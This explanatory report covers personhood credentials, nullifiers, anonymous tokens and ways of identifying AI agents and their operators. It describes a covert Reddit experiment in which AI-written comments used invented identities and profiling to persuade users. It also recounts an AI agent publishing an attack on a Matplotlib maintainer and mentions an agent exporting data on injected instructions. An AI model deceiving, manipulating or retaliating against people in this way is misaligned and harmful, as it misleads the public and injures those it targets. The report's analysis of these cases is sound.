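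Barnett's other main concern is that a government could pressure an issuer to refuse someone a credential, which would shut them out of every site that requires one. This is harder to address with better cryptography. More than 400 security researchers signed an open letter in 2026 arguing that age checks would do more harm than good. EFF shares their concern that a central identity system creates a single point of failure.

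Several independent issuers would help, but less if they all rely on the same state documents. In Porcelli's design, a state that revokes a person's identity credential stops them from getting new tokens, and any they already hold expire when the issuer next changes its key. In the age app, existing proofs would normally last no more than three months. A dissident could lose access this way even if the government had never found out what they wrote.

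## Proving that an account belongs to a person

A site has to limit how many accounts each person can open, or one operator could verify 500 accounts with a single unlinkable credential. Some proposals would enforce such a limit without asking for names. A covert experiment on Reddit showed how much a small team could do with only 34 accounts.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

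The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how their system worked:

1. It picked new posts that the models had enough knowledge to answer and randomly assigned each one to one of three kinds of reply.
2. For personalised replies, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
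4. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Kind of reply | What the models had to work with | Replies that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% |
| Personalised | The post and the guesses about its author | 18.0% |
| Community style | The post, with a model trained on past winning comments | 9.0% |
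| Written by other users | | 2.7% |

The gap between generic and personalised replies is too small to show that the guesses helped. The gap between AI and human replies is much larger, though the comparison favoured the AI. Each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes hurried comments from anyone who chose to answer. The researchers also excluded deleted posts, which left 478 of the 1,061 they had answered. Still, the personalised replies did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. A delta shows that someone reconsidered, but it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

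Many of the AI-written comments in the Reddit experiment included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43%. The experiment didn't compare comments with and without such claims, so it can't show how much the claims contributed to persuasion.

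The researchers wrote that no user of the forum had suggested the comments might be AI-generated. Reddit's spam filters did eventually hide 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata. But a limit on how often each account could post would probably have caught none of them, because the 1,532 comments averaged 45 per account, or one every two or three days.

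The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told users in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal. The university later said it would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

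A limit of one account per person wouldn't have kept the researchers out, because they were real people. Each could have verified one account and posted AI-written comments from it. One account could have posted all 1,532 comments at about 13 a day. But the limit would have made it much harder to keep up so many false identities, because anyone who looked at that account's history would have seen the same person claim to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a shelter worker.

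### Reddit's checks

In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company would need to know whether users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults. "But we never want to know your name or who you are," he added, as Social Media Today reported.

Reddit announced its system in March 2026. It asks for proof that a human runs an account only when the account shows signs of automation, and it may restrict accounts that fail, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). People who hide their network address may face these checks more often. Declared bots carry an "[App]" label. Reddit lets each community set its own rules on AI-written text, so the nurse's translated post wouldn't automatically break a sitewide rule.

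For now, people can pass Reddit's check that an account is run by a human by using Face ID or a passkey, which signs them in when they unlock their device. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit is also considering World ID, a credential obtained through an iris scan. Unlocking a phone doesn't give Reddit the person's name, but it shows only that somebody was probably there, so an operator with 500 accounts could unlock the same phone for all of them.

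Huffman has promised that no check will reveal a user's identity to Reddit or their posts to an outside company. That would limit what a subpoena to Reddit could reveal, but Reddit would still have the user's network addresses and any email address they gave. In October 2026, Huffman said Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). Reddit could then link more of what people read to their accounts, in addition to what they write.

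### Personhood credentials and nullifiers

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must be able to use a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms or trace them to the holder, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

The first requirement usually depends on a check in the physical world, such as an appointment in person or an official document, because software can't turn up at an office. The second depends on a *nullifier*, a one-way code derived from a secret, which exposes repeated use without exposing the user:

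nullifier = F(secret, site, period)

The function F always gives the same code for the same three inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. In one version, each combination of site and period has a public number. The user's phone raises that number to the power of the secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, here 23.

| Site and period | Public number | Nurse's code (secret 6) | Another user's code (secret 9) |
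|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, 2026 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Forum, 2027 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Job site, 2026 | 10 | 6 | 20 |

With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret in a minute. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can. The nurse would use the code like this:

1. At enrolment, the nurse's phone creates the secret. The issuer checks that the nurse is a person who hasn't enrolled before, and signs a credential tied to the secret without seeing it.
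2. When the nurse joins the forum in 2026, the phone sends the code 8. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the code comes from the secret behind a valid credential.
3. The forum stores 8 beside the nurse's pseudonym. If the nurse tries to open a second account that year, the phone can only produce 8 again, and the forum refuses.
4. If the moderators ban the nurse, they put 8 on a blocklist. They still don't know whom they have banned.
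5. The job site receives 6, and the two sites can't tell that 6 and 8 came from the same person.

A nullifier would make bans harder to evade. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, and their owners can often register new ones. With a nullifier, a banned user would have to wait for the next period or find someone else's credential.

The length of the period therefore matters to both hypothetical users. With a one-month period, a banned operator can return every month. If the period never ends, a ban lasts for life, even when moderators impose it by mistake. Hospital managers who got the nurse banned through false complaints could then keep the nurse off the forum permanently, whereas today the nurse could come back under another name.

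### Holding the operator to a few accounts

A site can allow each person up to *k* accounts, rather than just one, by letting the phone add a number from 1 to *k* to the function's inputs. If *k* is 3, the nurse can produce three codes that look unrelated. The nurse could then discuss the hospital under one pseudonym and gardening under another, and the forum couldn't tell that both belonged to the same person.

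The operator could also open three accounts, but a fourth would repeat an earlier code. To run 500, the operator would need 166 accomplices.

If a site accepts several issuers, a person can use a credential from each. Porcelli gives the resulting limit as a sum:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

Here N is the number of identities one person can have on the site in one period, and each k is the limit set by one of the *m* issuers. A forum that accepted four issuers with a limit of one each would allow four accounts per person. The formula holds only if every issuer is honest. A dishonest issuer could supply the operator with all 500 by signing credentials for people who don't exist, and every site that accepted that issuer would be exposed until it stopped doing so.

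### Irises, accounts and state records

The cryptography can't establish that two credentials belong to different people. Each design has to get that fact from somewhere else.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, uses iris scans to check that each person signs up only once. A device called an Orb turns an image of the person's iris into a code, and World checks that the code doesn't match an earlier one. The person's phone can then produce zero-knowledge proofs with a different nullifier for each service. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tinder was expanding its use of World to show that a real person is behind a profile.

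Matching irises becomes harder as the system grows, because each new code has to differ from all the others. Among 18 million people there are about 162 trillion pairs. At a hypothetical error rate of one false match per trillion pairs, the system would produce about 160 false matches. With eight billion people, the same rate would produce about 32 million. Each false match could shut out a real person because the system mistook them for someone else.

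PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, relies on things that are hard to acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. Cloudflare is developing it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, TechSpot reports. Mozilla's *PACT* describes three steps:

1. A company that knows the user, called an *anchor*, gives their browser some anonymous endorsements. A VPN provider might do this for its subscribers.
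2. The browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a *moderator*, which is often the site itself. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts vouched for the user, but not which one.
3. The browser shows the credential on each visit. The moderator raises or lowers a hidden balance inside it, without seeing the total, or cuts off access by refusing to return an updated credential.

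The last step fixes a problem with earlier anonymous tokens, which nobody could cancel individually after a client misbehaved. But PACT doesn't limit people to one credential each, since someone with five subscriptions might get five endorsements. Porcelli objects that these anchors cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. Mozilla designed the system mainly to counter high-volume abuse, such as comment spam. It would have done little about the Zurich accounts, which posted every two or three days.

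Moderators also can't give more initial access to users with better anchors, because that would reveal which anchor each user had, so they have to start everyone at a level that is safe for the weakest anchor. But PACT leaves people without an endorsement no worse off than they are today, because they can still solve a puzzle or log in.

Draft specifications for PACT include an option based on official documents, with one nullifier per document in each period. According to Porcelli, this code doesn't depend on the site. In the example above, the forum and the job site would receive the same code from the nurse, so they could link the accounts. The alternative would be to let the nurse use the document on only one site per period.

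Porcelli's proposal, the Clear Human Web, relies on the identity data that every European Union state must issue once per person for the new digital wallets. An issuer would check this data and give the user's browser *k* blind-signed tokens to use at sites.

The table shows what each design reveals through its credentials. In every design, a site also sees the visitor's network address unless the visitor hides it.

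| Design | What a site learns | What the issuer learns | What the state can learn | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | That a verified person is present, and their code for that service | The iris code and the fact of enrolment, but not which sites the person visits | Whatever enrolment records it can demand | Yes |
| PACT | Whether the visitor is within its limit | The anchor already has the user's account, but can't see where they use its endorsements | Whatever account records it can demand from the anchor | No, only draft specifications |
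| Clear Human Web, first version | That the token is valid and who issued it, which may reveal a country | That a holder of state identity data collected tokens, and when, but not where they spend them | Who holds tokens and how often they renew them, if it runs the issuer or gets its records | No |
| Clear Human Web, final version | The visitor's code for that site and period | There is no separate issuer | Only what it knew when it issued the identity data | No, the wallets lack the necessary functions |

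All three designs could keep the issuer from getting a list of the sites the nurse visits. But a badge such as "verified by World" could still narrow the search for the nurse. World has about 1.1 million users in North America, fewer than one person in 300, so the nurse might be the only World user among the 40 people with access to the hospital's records. The managers would have to find out who had been scanned, but a colleague might remember the nurse mentioning it. A credential that nearly everyone holds would avoid this problem.

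The first version of the Clear Human Web also wouldn't limit the operator to *k* accounts. Its tokens open sessions for reading, and a site can't recognise the same person later. If *k* were 100 a month, the operator could register 100 accounts each month and have 500 by the fifth month. A forum could prevent this by requiring a fresh token every month to keep each account active, but current wallets let a user delete the pseudonym under which the issuer counts tokens, create a new one and collect *k* more. Porcelli says comments and votes need the final version, in which the site can recognise and refuse a person without being able to learn their name.

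### Rented credentials

An operator who can't forge credentials can pay people for theirs. Idena, a network that tried to limit each person to one account, made everyone take a test at the same time so that nobody could take it twice. Ohlhaver and colleagues, cited by Porcelli, found that many accounts still ended up in hidden pools. Most pools belonged to "puppeteers", who used other people's keys and may not always have paid for them. In May 2022, 23 operators held roughly 40% or more of Idena's accounts.

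The test may have worked as intended, since real people took it, but it couldn't show who controlled the accounts afterwards. The figure shows that renting can happen on a large scale and be hard to detect from outside. It doesn't predict how many people would rent out a credential for posting on a town forum, because Idena's accounts earned cryptocurrency, which gave people a reason to collect them.

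Hiring people has also become easier to automate. Porcelli cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks, including credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost the same, the operator would need about $12,500 to recruit 499 people. Paying a service to solve 500 puzzles costs $2.50 at most, so a limit of one account per person would make the campaign about 5,000 times as expensive. That cost would probably deter a spammer, but a property developer trying to win a planning dispute might pay it.

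Researchers have proposed ways to make renting out a credential riskier for its owner. In one, a token reveals its owner if someone uses it too many times in the same place, though this could expose an honest user because of a software error. In another, anyone who rents a credential can also steal the secret behind it, so the owner has to trust the renter. Neither proposal is part of a current standard.

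### Breaches, bans and missing documents

Enrolment can create records that put users at risk no matter how private the later proofs are. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised an outside company that handled its customer support. The attackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Many of these users had sent the images to appeal a decision about their age.

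An issuer of personhood credentials would need an appeals process, as Discord did for its age checks. Even if the ordinary check deletes its images immediately, people it wrongly rejects may have to send documents to staff. The false iris matches described above would create such cases, and a person whose iris data is stolen can't replace the iris as they could a passport.

World says it splits each iris code into pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read it alone. That should make a breach less harmful, but it hasn't satisfied regulators:

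- Brazil barred World in January 2025 from offering people compensation for their biometric data, Biometric Update reported.
- Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025 after public complaints, and in Kenya World faced an order to delete the data it had collected, according to Biometric Update.
- The Philippines ordered it to stop collecting data in October 2025, citing invalid consent and excessive collection, according to OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025).
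- Thailand blocked the scans and ordered World to delete 1.2 million of them, The Record reported.

The stated reasons mostly concern problems with payment and consent that better cryptography can't fix. Someone who badly needs the money may not feel free to refuse a scan, and may be more willing to rent out the credential afterwards.

Deletion orders also make it harder for World to limit each person to one credential. Once World has deleted a person's iris code, it has nothing to compare with a later scan, so that person could enrol again. To maintain the limit, World would have to cancel the old credentials or keep some of the data that regulators want it to destroy.

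The Clear Human Web needs no new biometric database, but it excludes anyone without European identity data in a wallet, including residents of other countries and people who lack a suitable phone. An undocumented migrant could use World or PACT more easily. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers partly for this reason, so that people can choose, for example, to show an official document, have a biometric scan or ask people they know to vouch for them.

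### One person, several names

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2025 essay that limiting people to one credential each could weaken pseudonymity even if the proofs were perfectly private. People now keep separate accounts for work, friends and subjects they don't want connected to either, and they can abandon an account that has become risky. If every major site allowed only one account per person, everything a person did on a site would be under one name.

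That would be dangerous for the nurse. Suppose they had used the forum for years to talk about gardening, their children and night shifts. If they had to post the falsified records from the same account, the managers could search its whole history for clues to the nurse's identity. Unlinkability between sites would not help, because all the clues would be on one site.

Buterin preferred a system with many issuers, in which people can easily get a few identities but must pay a lot for hundreds. As a rough ideal, he suggested that the total cost should rise with the square of the number of identities, so if one cost $1, three would cost $9 and 500 would cost $250,000. The nurse needs only two or three accounts, so such a system could give them a fresh pseudonym while making the operator's campaign very expensive. A single issuer that set *k* at 3 would offer the nurse much the same protection,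 but everyone would depend on that issuer.

A system with many issuers works only if sites accept more than one of them. Buterin acknowledged that if one credential became almost universal, sites could demand it, and people would be back to a single identity. Wider adoption of a credential makes it reveal less about the nurse, because more people share it, but also makes it easier for sites to insist on it.

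Buterin also warned that governments could force people to reveal their secrets. A nullifier always gives the same result for the same inputs, so anyone who has the nurse's secret can calculate their code for every site and period. If the police got the secret from the nurse's phone, they could calculate that the nurse's code for the forum in 2026 was 8, then ask the forum which account had that code. The nurse would be exposed even if they had deleted the app's history and the issuer couldn't trace the credential. With an ordinary throwaway account, the nurse could deny having written a post, but here the matching code would show that the account had used their credential.

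## Identifying AI agents and the people behind them

Some accounts openly belong to AI agents, so checking whether a human holds them is pointless. If such an agent does harm, the victim needs to know who can stop it and who is accountable for it. In February 2026, a volunteer on a software project had no way to find this out.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to the library (Willison, 2026). The account appeared to run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people operate AI agents on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new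 code, and that he had written up this task for beginners to learn from.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. It said he had rejected the code because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

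Shambaugh used GitHub's public activity data to reconstruct the agent's working hours. In a later post on his website, The Shamblog, he reported that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who set up the agent or whether that person ordered the attack.

The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but didn't explain why they had left the agent running for six days afterwards. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh, who didn't have the agent's private logs, estimated a 75% chance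 that the agent had acted without instructions to attack, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent.

Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, which was true for him and the public. GitHub presumably held an email address and network addresses for the account, and the model providers may have held payment details. A court could have demanded these records, although the use of several providers would have slowed the search. Shambaugh mentions no such attempt in his posts.

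Shambaugh got part of what he wanted without learning the operator's name. He had invited the operator to write to him anonymously and prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. After the operator came forward, he asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. Being able to contact the operator was enough to stop the agent, though a claim for damages would have required a defendant.

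### Software, company and principal

An agent's identifier can name the software, the company that runs it, or the principal for whom it acts. These were very different in the Matplotlib case from what they would be for a hosted assistant such as Meta's Muse:

| What the identifier names | Matplotlib case | Hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenClaw, with models from several providers | Muse |
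| Company running the agent | None, because the operator ran it themselves | Meta |
| Principal | The anonymous operator | The user who set the task |

People worked out early on that the agent ran on OpenClaw, but knowing this did little to help Shambaugh. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) adds that engineers are often unclear about whether "agent" means a piece of software or one running copy of it. An agent can also create a subagent for part of a task, so a site may have to decide which of them to identify.

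In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information about it. A victim could then find out whom to contact to shut it down, whereas Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for that information. They thought IDs were most warranted for systems that can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people.

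*Visibility into AI Agents*, another 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, considers agent identifiers alongside monitoring and activity logs, and discusses how these could affect privacy and the concentration of power. An ID that changes with every session reveals less to outsiders than a permanent one. However, the company running the agent can usually look up who started the session, so its users' privacy depends on who can force it to identify them.

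### One request through Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth identifies the company. Suppose the nurse asks a hosted agent to post the translated report on the forum:

| Step | What happens | Who learns the nurse's identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | The nurse logs in to the agent company's service and gives the agent the text | The company, if the account or text identifies the nurse |
| 2. Signed request | The company's software signs the request with a private key. The signature covers the forum's domain and an expiry time | Nobody else |
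| 3. Published key | The forum gets the matching public key from a directory that the company publishes | Nobody else |
| 4. Check | The forum uses the public key to verify the signature | Nobody else. The forum learns only which company sent the request |

Without signatures, any program can claim to be a well-known agent by copying its name into a request. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the agent's private key. Copying an old signature doesn't help much, because it works only on the forum it was made for and soon expires.

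Visa and Mastercard have both built systems for shopping agents on top of Web Bot Auth, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*. But a valid Web Bot Auth signature shows only who sent a request, and a site still has to decide whether to trust the sender. Many sites leave that decision to Cloudflare, which keeps a list of verified bots. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but criticises Cloudflare's role as gatekeeping, since operators have to apply, meet its policies and send enough traffic. A small group of exiles running its own agent might not send enough traffic to qualify, even if it behaved honestly.

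### Passing on the user's permission

A signature from the company doesn't show that the nurse authorised the post. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to prove this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In simplified form, the same request would go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Who learns the nurse's identity |
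|---|---|---|
| 1. User token | An identity provider checks the nurse's login and issues a signed token about them | The provider, which already holds the nurse's account |
| 2. Agent token | A second token describes the agent and who runs it | Nobody else |
| 3. Delegation token | The nurse approves a third token, which refers to the other two and sets limits, such as one post on this forum before midnight | The agent company, if the user token identifies the nurse |
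| 4. Request | The agent presents its authority to the forum | The forum, if the token data it receives identifies the nurse |
| 5. Check and log | The forum checks the signatures and limits, then records the request | Anyone who later obtains a log that identifies the nurse |

This record can protect the user as well as expose them. Many agents now act with their user's login token, so the site logs the agent's actions as the user's. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and follows its hidden instructions to export a customer list. The log shows an employee exporting the list at two in the morning. A token that names both the employee and the agent would at least show that software made the request.

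The OpenID Foundation, the standards body responsible for OpenID Connect, also wants delegation to replace this kind of impersonation. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) supports selective disclosure for agents, so the forum might learn that a registered nurse had authorised one post without learning which nurse. Flanagan notes that a site can establish that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave that permission.

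OpenID Connect already lets an identity provider give each site a different code for the same user. If the nurse's tokens used such codes, the forum and a job site couldn't match them. The provider could still connect both codes to the nurse, so someone could identify the nurse through a legal demand to the provider. Separate codes also don't help if the user token includes an email address, which many sites routinely request.

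### Blocking one user among many

A site that can identify only the company behind an agent can't tell that company's users apart. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls such a company an intermediary and describes the problem as "transitive trust", because a site may trust the company without trusting everyone who uses its agent. Suppose an agent has a million users and one of them floods a forum with abuse. The forum can either block the company, which also shuts out the other 999,999 users, or let the abuse continue.

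The problem is worse when a few companies run most of the agents. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests a security firm observed in a month.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on November 5, argues that sites need to recognise the user behind a hosted agent, because otherwise they see only the intermediary. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the post sets out an "Intermediation Principle", under which sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" people who use agents much as if they had visited directly. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take the idea to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

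Cloudflare already offers its customers a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare's Jin-Hee Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, described how the identifier works when the company introduced it. For an agent on the forum, the process would be:

1. The agent logs in to the forum with a user's name, such as "nightshift".
2. Cloudflare, which handles the forum's traffic, hashes the username into a code that is specific to the forum's domain.
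3. The forum's staff see the code beside that account's activity, including where it logged in from and with which browser.
4. If the account misbehaves, they block its code. Everyone else who uses the same agent can carry on.

Lee says Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself as part of this service. The code stays the same as long as the username does, so changing IP addresses or agents doesn't evade the block.

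However, the code identifies an account rather than a person, so the operator of the 500 fake residents would have 500 different codes, and a banned user could return with a new username. An agent that never logs in would have no code, because it has no username to hash. Southern reports that most of the observed agent requests went to product and search pages, which people can often view without an account, so the code may not cover much of what agents do.

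### When the code becomes a tracking code

The domain limits how far a Hashed User ID can follow someone. An agent company could instead give each of its users one code and send it to every site. With invented codes for the nurse, the two designs compare like this:

| Design | Code on the forum | Code on the job site | Can the sites match the accounts by code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash of the username, specific to each domain | 7f3a | c218 | No |
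| One code per user from the agent company | 51be | 51be | Yes |

The second design would make it easier to ban the operator, whose 500 accounts would share a code if they all belonged to one customer of the agent company. It would also let any two sites match their users, which could connect the nurse's anonymous report to the nurse's job application. The agent company could prevent this by using the customer's account to create a different code for each site. The forum could still spot the operator, but the agent company could still link each customer's codes across sites.

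Even a hash specific to one site links an account's activity over time. A forum can already do this with usernames, so the hash adds little to what it knows about an account's posts. But Cloudflare processes logins for many sites and can calculate the hash for any username it sees. Keeping a person's forum and job site accounts separate therefore depends partly on Cloudflare not using that ability to link the two.

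Cloudflare is also experimenting with Forwarded, a standard header designed for proxies, to pass on information about an agent's end user. The header can carry either the user's IP address or a label that hides it. A random label that changed with each visit would reveal little, but the nurse's home IP address would give the forum the clue that the hosted agent had concealed.

Flanagan is particularly worried about information that links a person's acts across services. An airline that sees someone browse flights learns a few dates and destinations. It could learn far more from an agent's instructions, which might reveal a medical condition and a job interview the user is keeping from their employer. No company involved in the booking needs all of that, but a detailed record of what the user authorised could contain it.

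Cloudflare has also proposed a more private way to block one user, based on anonymous credentials. These would work much like the tokens that vouch for a person. Cloudflare says a site could limit a misbehaving agent without cutting off honest users of the same platform or receiving a lasting identifier for the agent's user.

### Whether agents have a claim to anonymity

Although an AI agent is software, identifying its principal can take away a person's anonymity. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues that people who run bots and have "nothing to hide" should get easier access by declaring themselves. That is reasonable to ask of a company whose crawler visits millions of pages, but it is a much bigger demand on someone whose agent acts only for them, because it would identify them personally.

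The law article *How to Count AIs* makes a serious case for tying AI agents to the people behind them. It points out that agents can copy themselves, split up or disappear, which makes it hard to say which one caused a harm. A court also can't fine a copy that no longer exists. The article argues that the law first needs a way to connect what an agent does to humans who can be held responsible. It also proposes a new kind of company through which agents would act, which would leave a lasting legal entity to sue.

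The Matplotlib case supports this argument, because Shambaugh could describe the agent's behaviour in detail but had nobody to sue. But a principal can be held responsible without being identified to the public, or even to the site. The agent company could keep the principal's name and disclose it under a court order, though this would have worked for Shambaugh only if a company had been running the agent.

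A dissident might ask a hosted agent to read several banned news sites and summarise them. The dissident could normally visit those sites directly without giving a name. Requiring the agent to identify its principal would create a record that a human reader doesn't leave. Cloudflare's own principle that an intermediary shouldn't change the relationship between a user and a site counts against such a requirement. Macgregor (2026) quotes an article in Tech Policy Press which argues that the open web depends on people being able to read and analyse public information without identifying themselves first.

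The agent could even hide the dissident better than an ordinary browser would. Someone watching the dissident's internet connection would see traffic to the agent company, but not which news sites the agent visited. Each site would see only the company, so it couldn't tell which of the company's users was reading. For the same reason, it couldn't single out one abuser to block. But the agent company may hold the instructions, the articles and the summary, so a dissident who fears a government with power over the company would be safer reading through Tor.

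Publishing is a harder case because a post can harm someone. If a dissident asks an agent to publish an article under a pseudonym, anyone the article defames has the same interest in a remedy as if the dissident had published it directly. Using an agent doesn't give the dissident any extra right to escape a valid court order. Nor does it give the public more reason to know the dissident's name, at least when one person has approved one article.

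The case for disclosure is stronger for the operator's 500 agents, because they make one principal look like many. Impact, which Chan and colleagues emphasise, would be a poor test by itself of who must disclose, because the nurse's single post could affect a whole hospital while each of the operator's comments might seem trivial. Counting the accounts or agents that one principal controls would distinguish the two cases better, although someone would still have to detect that the accounts shared a principal.

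### Agents that declare nothing

All these schemes depend on the cooperation of the agent or the company running it. Websites usually tell bots to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which addresses each bot by name. When Amazon wanted to keep Meta's Muse agent off its site, Muse had no declared name to put in the file, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12, 2026, but few carried a signature by the end of that month, according to Rijo (2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

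Meta could sign all of Muse's requests. That option doesn't exist for an agent that works inside a person's own browser, where there may be no company between the user and the site. Such an agent uses its user's login, IP address and browsing history. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a site may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Cloudflare's November post deals mainly with hosted agents and treats local ones such as OpenClaw separately, so the Matplotlib agent belonged to the group that its proposals cover least.

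A law could require local agents to declare themselves, but a dishonest operator could remove the declaration from open-source software. If the nurse complied, the nurse's agent would be labeled while the operator's agents passed as people. Sites could respond by challenging every visitor without a signature, which would again fall hardest on people who use Tor or refuse to log in.

Loosemore recommends checking an agent's signature and permission when it provides them, and also limiting the action. A service might cap spending, ask the user to confirm anything irreversible, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. These measures work even if the service can't tell who is clicking. They suit a bank transfer or a benefit claim, where a mistake would usually hurt the account holder. They would have helped Shambaugh much less, because a confirmation request would have gone to the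 agent's operator, and Shambaugh had no account through which to undo the post.

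## Anonymity that an authority can lift

Shambaugh could have sued if some authority had been able to connect the agent to the person running it. Under *identity escrow*, a user stays anonymous to sites and the public until a designated authority lifts the anonymity. The cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank introduced the term in 1998, and the idea remains the main proposed compromise between named and untraceable users. South Korea's rule left identity records with each website, but under identity escrow the site never receives them.

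The most detailed plan to apply this to AI agents comes from China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity layer that ties each agent to a verified person or company without revealing their identity to any business.

### Two agencies with half the answer each

The design, which He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, divides the information as follows:

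| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police | The person's verified identity and a reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center (SIC), a public body under the economic planning agency | The same reference number and the agents attached to it | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain | Each agent's public address and key | The reference number and the name |
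| A site the agent uses | A record of which agent made each request | The reference number and the name |

An individual would join the system like this:

1. The person opens SIC's app, which sends them to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks who they are, partly with a face scan, and returns only a confirmation and the reference number.
2. SIC gives the person a pseudonymous identifier.
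3. The person installs SIC's connector software beside the agent on their own device. The agent creates a pair of keys, and SIC signs a credential that links the public key to the identifier.
4. When the agent contacts a site that requires accountability, it uses the credential to prove that a verified person is behind it. The site stores the proof.

Only the reference number links the two halves, and no credential contains it. The ministry gives each of the other organisations a different number for the same person, like the site-specific codes in OpenID Connect.

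The ministry's half already exists as a national online ID. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports that more than six million people had activated one by May 2025. Nationality For All (2026) reports that enrolment is voluntary and requires an identity document, a face scan and a mobile phone number.

Linking an agent is voluntary too, though sites can refuse unlinked agents. Chinese platforms already know who their users are, so an agent that posts through its user's ordinary account would gain little privacy from the platform.

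### From a harmful act to a name

Suppose the operator of the 500 fake residents lived in China and had linked all the agents to this system. One of them posts a false claim that a local baker poisoned customers. With invented codes, the trace would run as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The forum finds the proof it stored with the post | The agent's address, resident212 |
| The baker complains, and a legal authority opens a case | The authority can now demand records |
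| The authority orders SIC to look up resident212 | Reference number 7719 |
| The authority orders the ministry to look up 7719 | A name |

SIC never learns the name, and the ministry never learns which agent prompted the request. Only the legal authority holds both halves.

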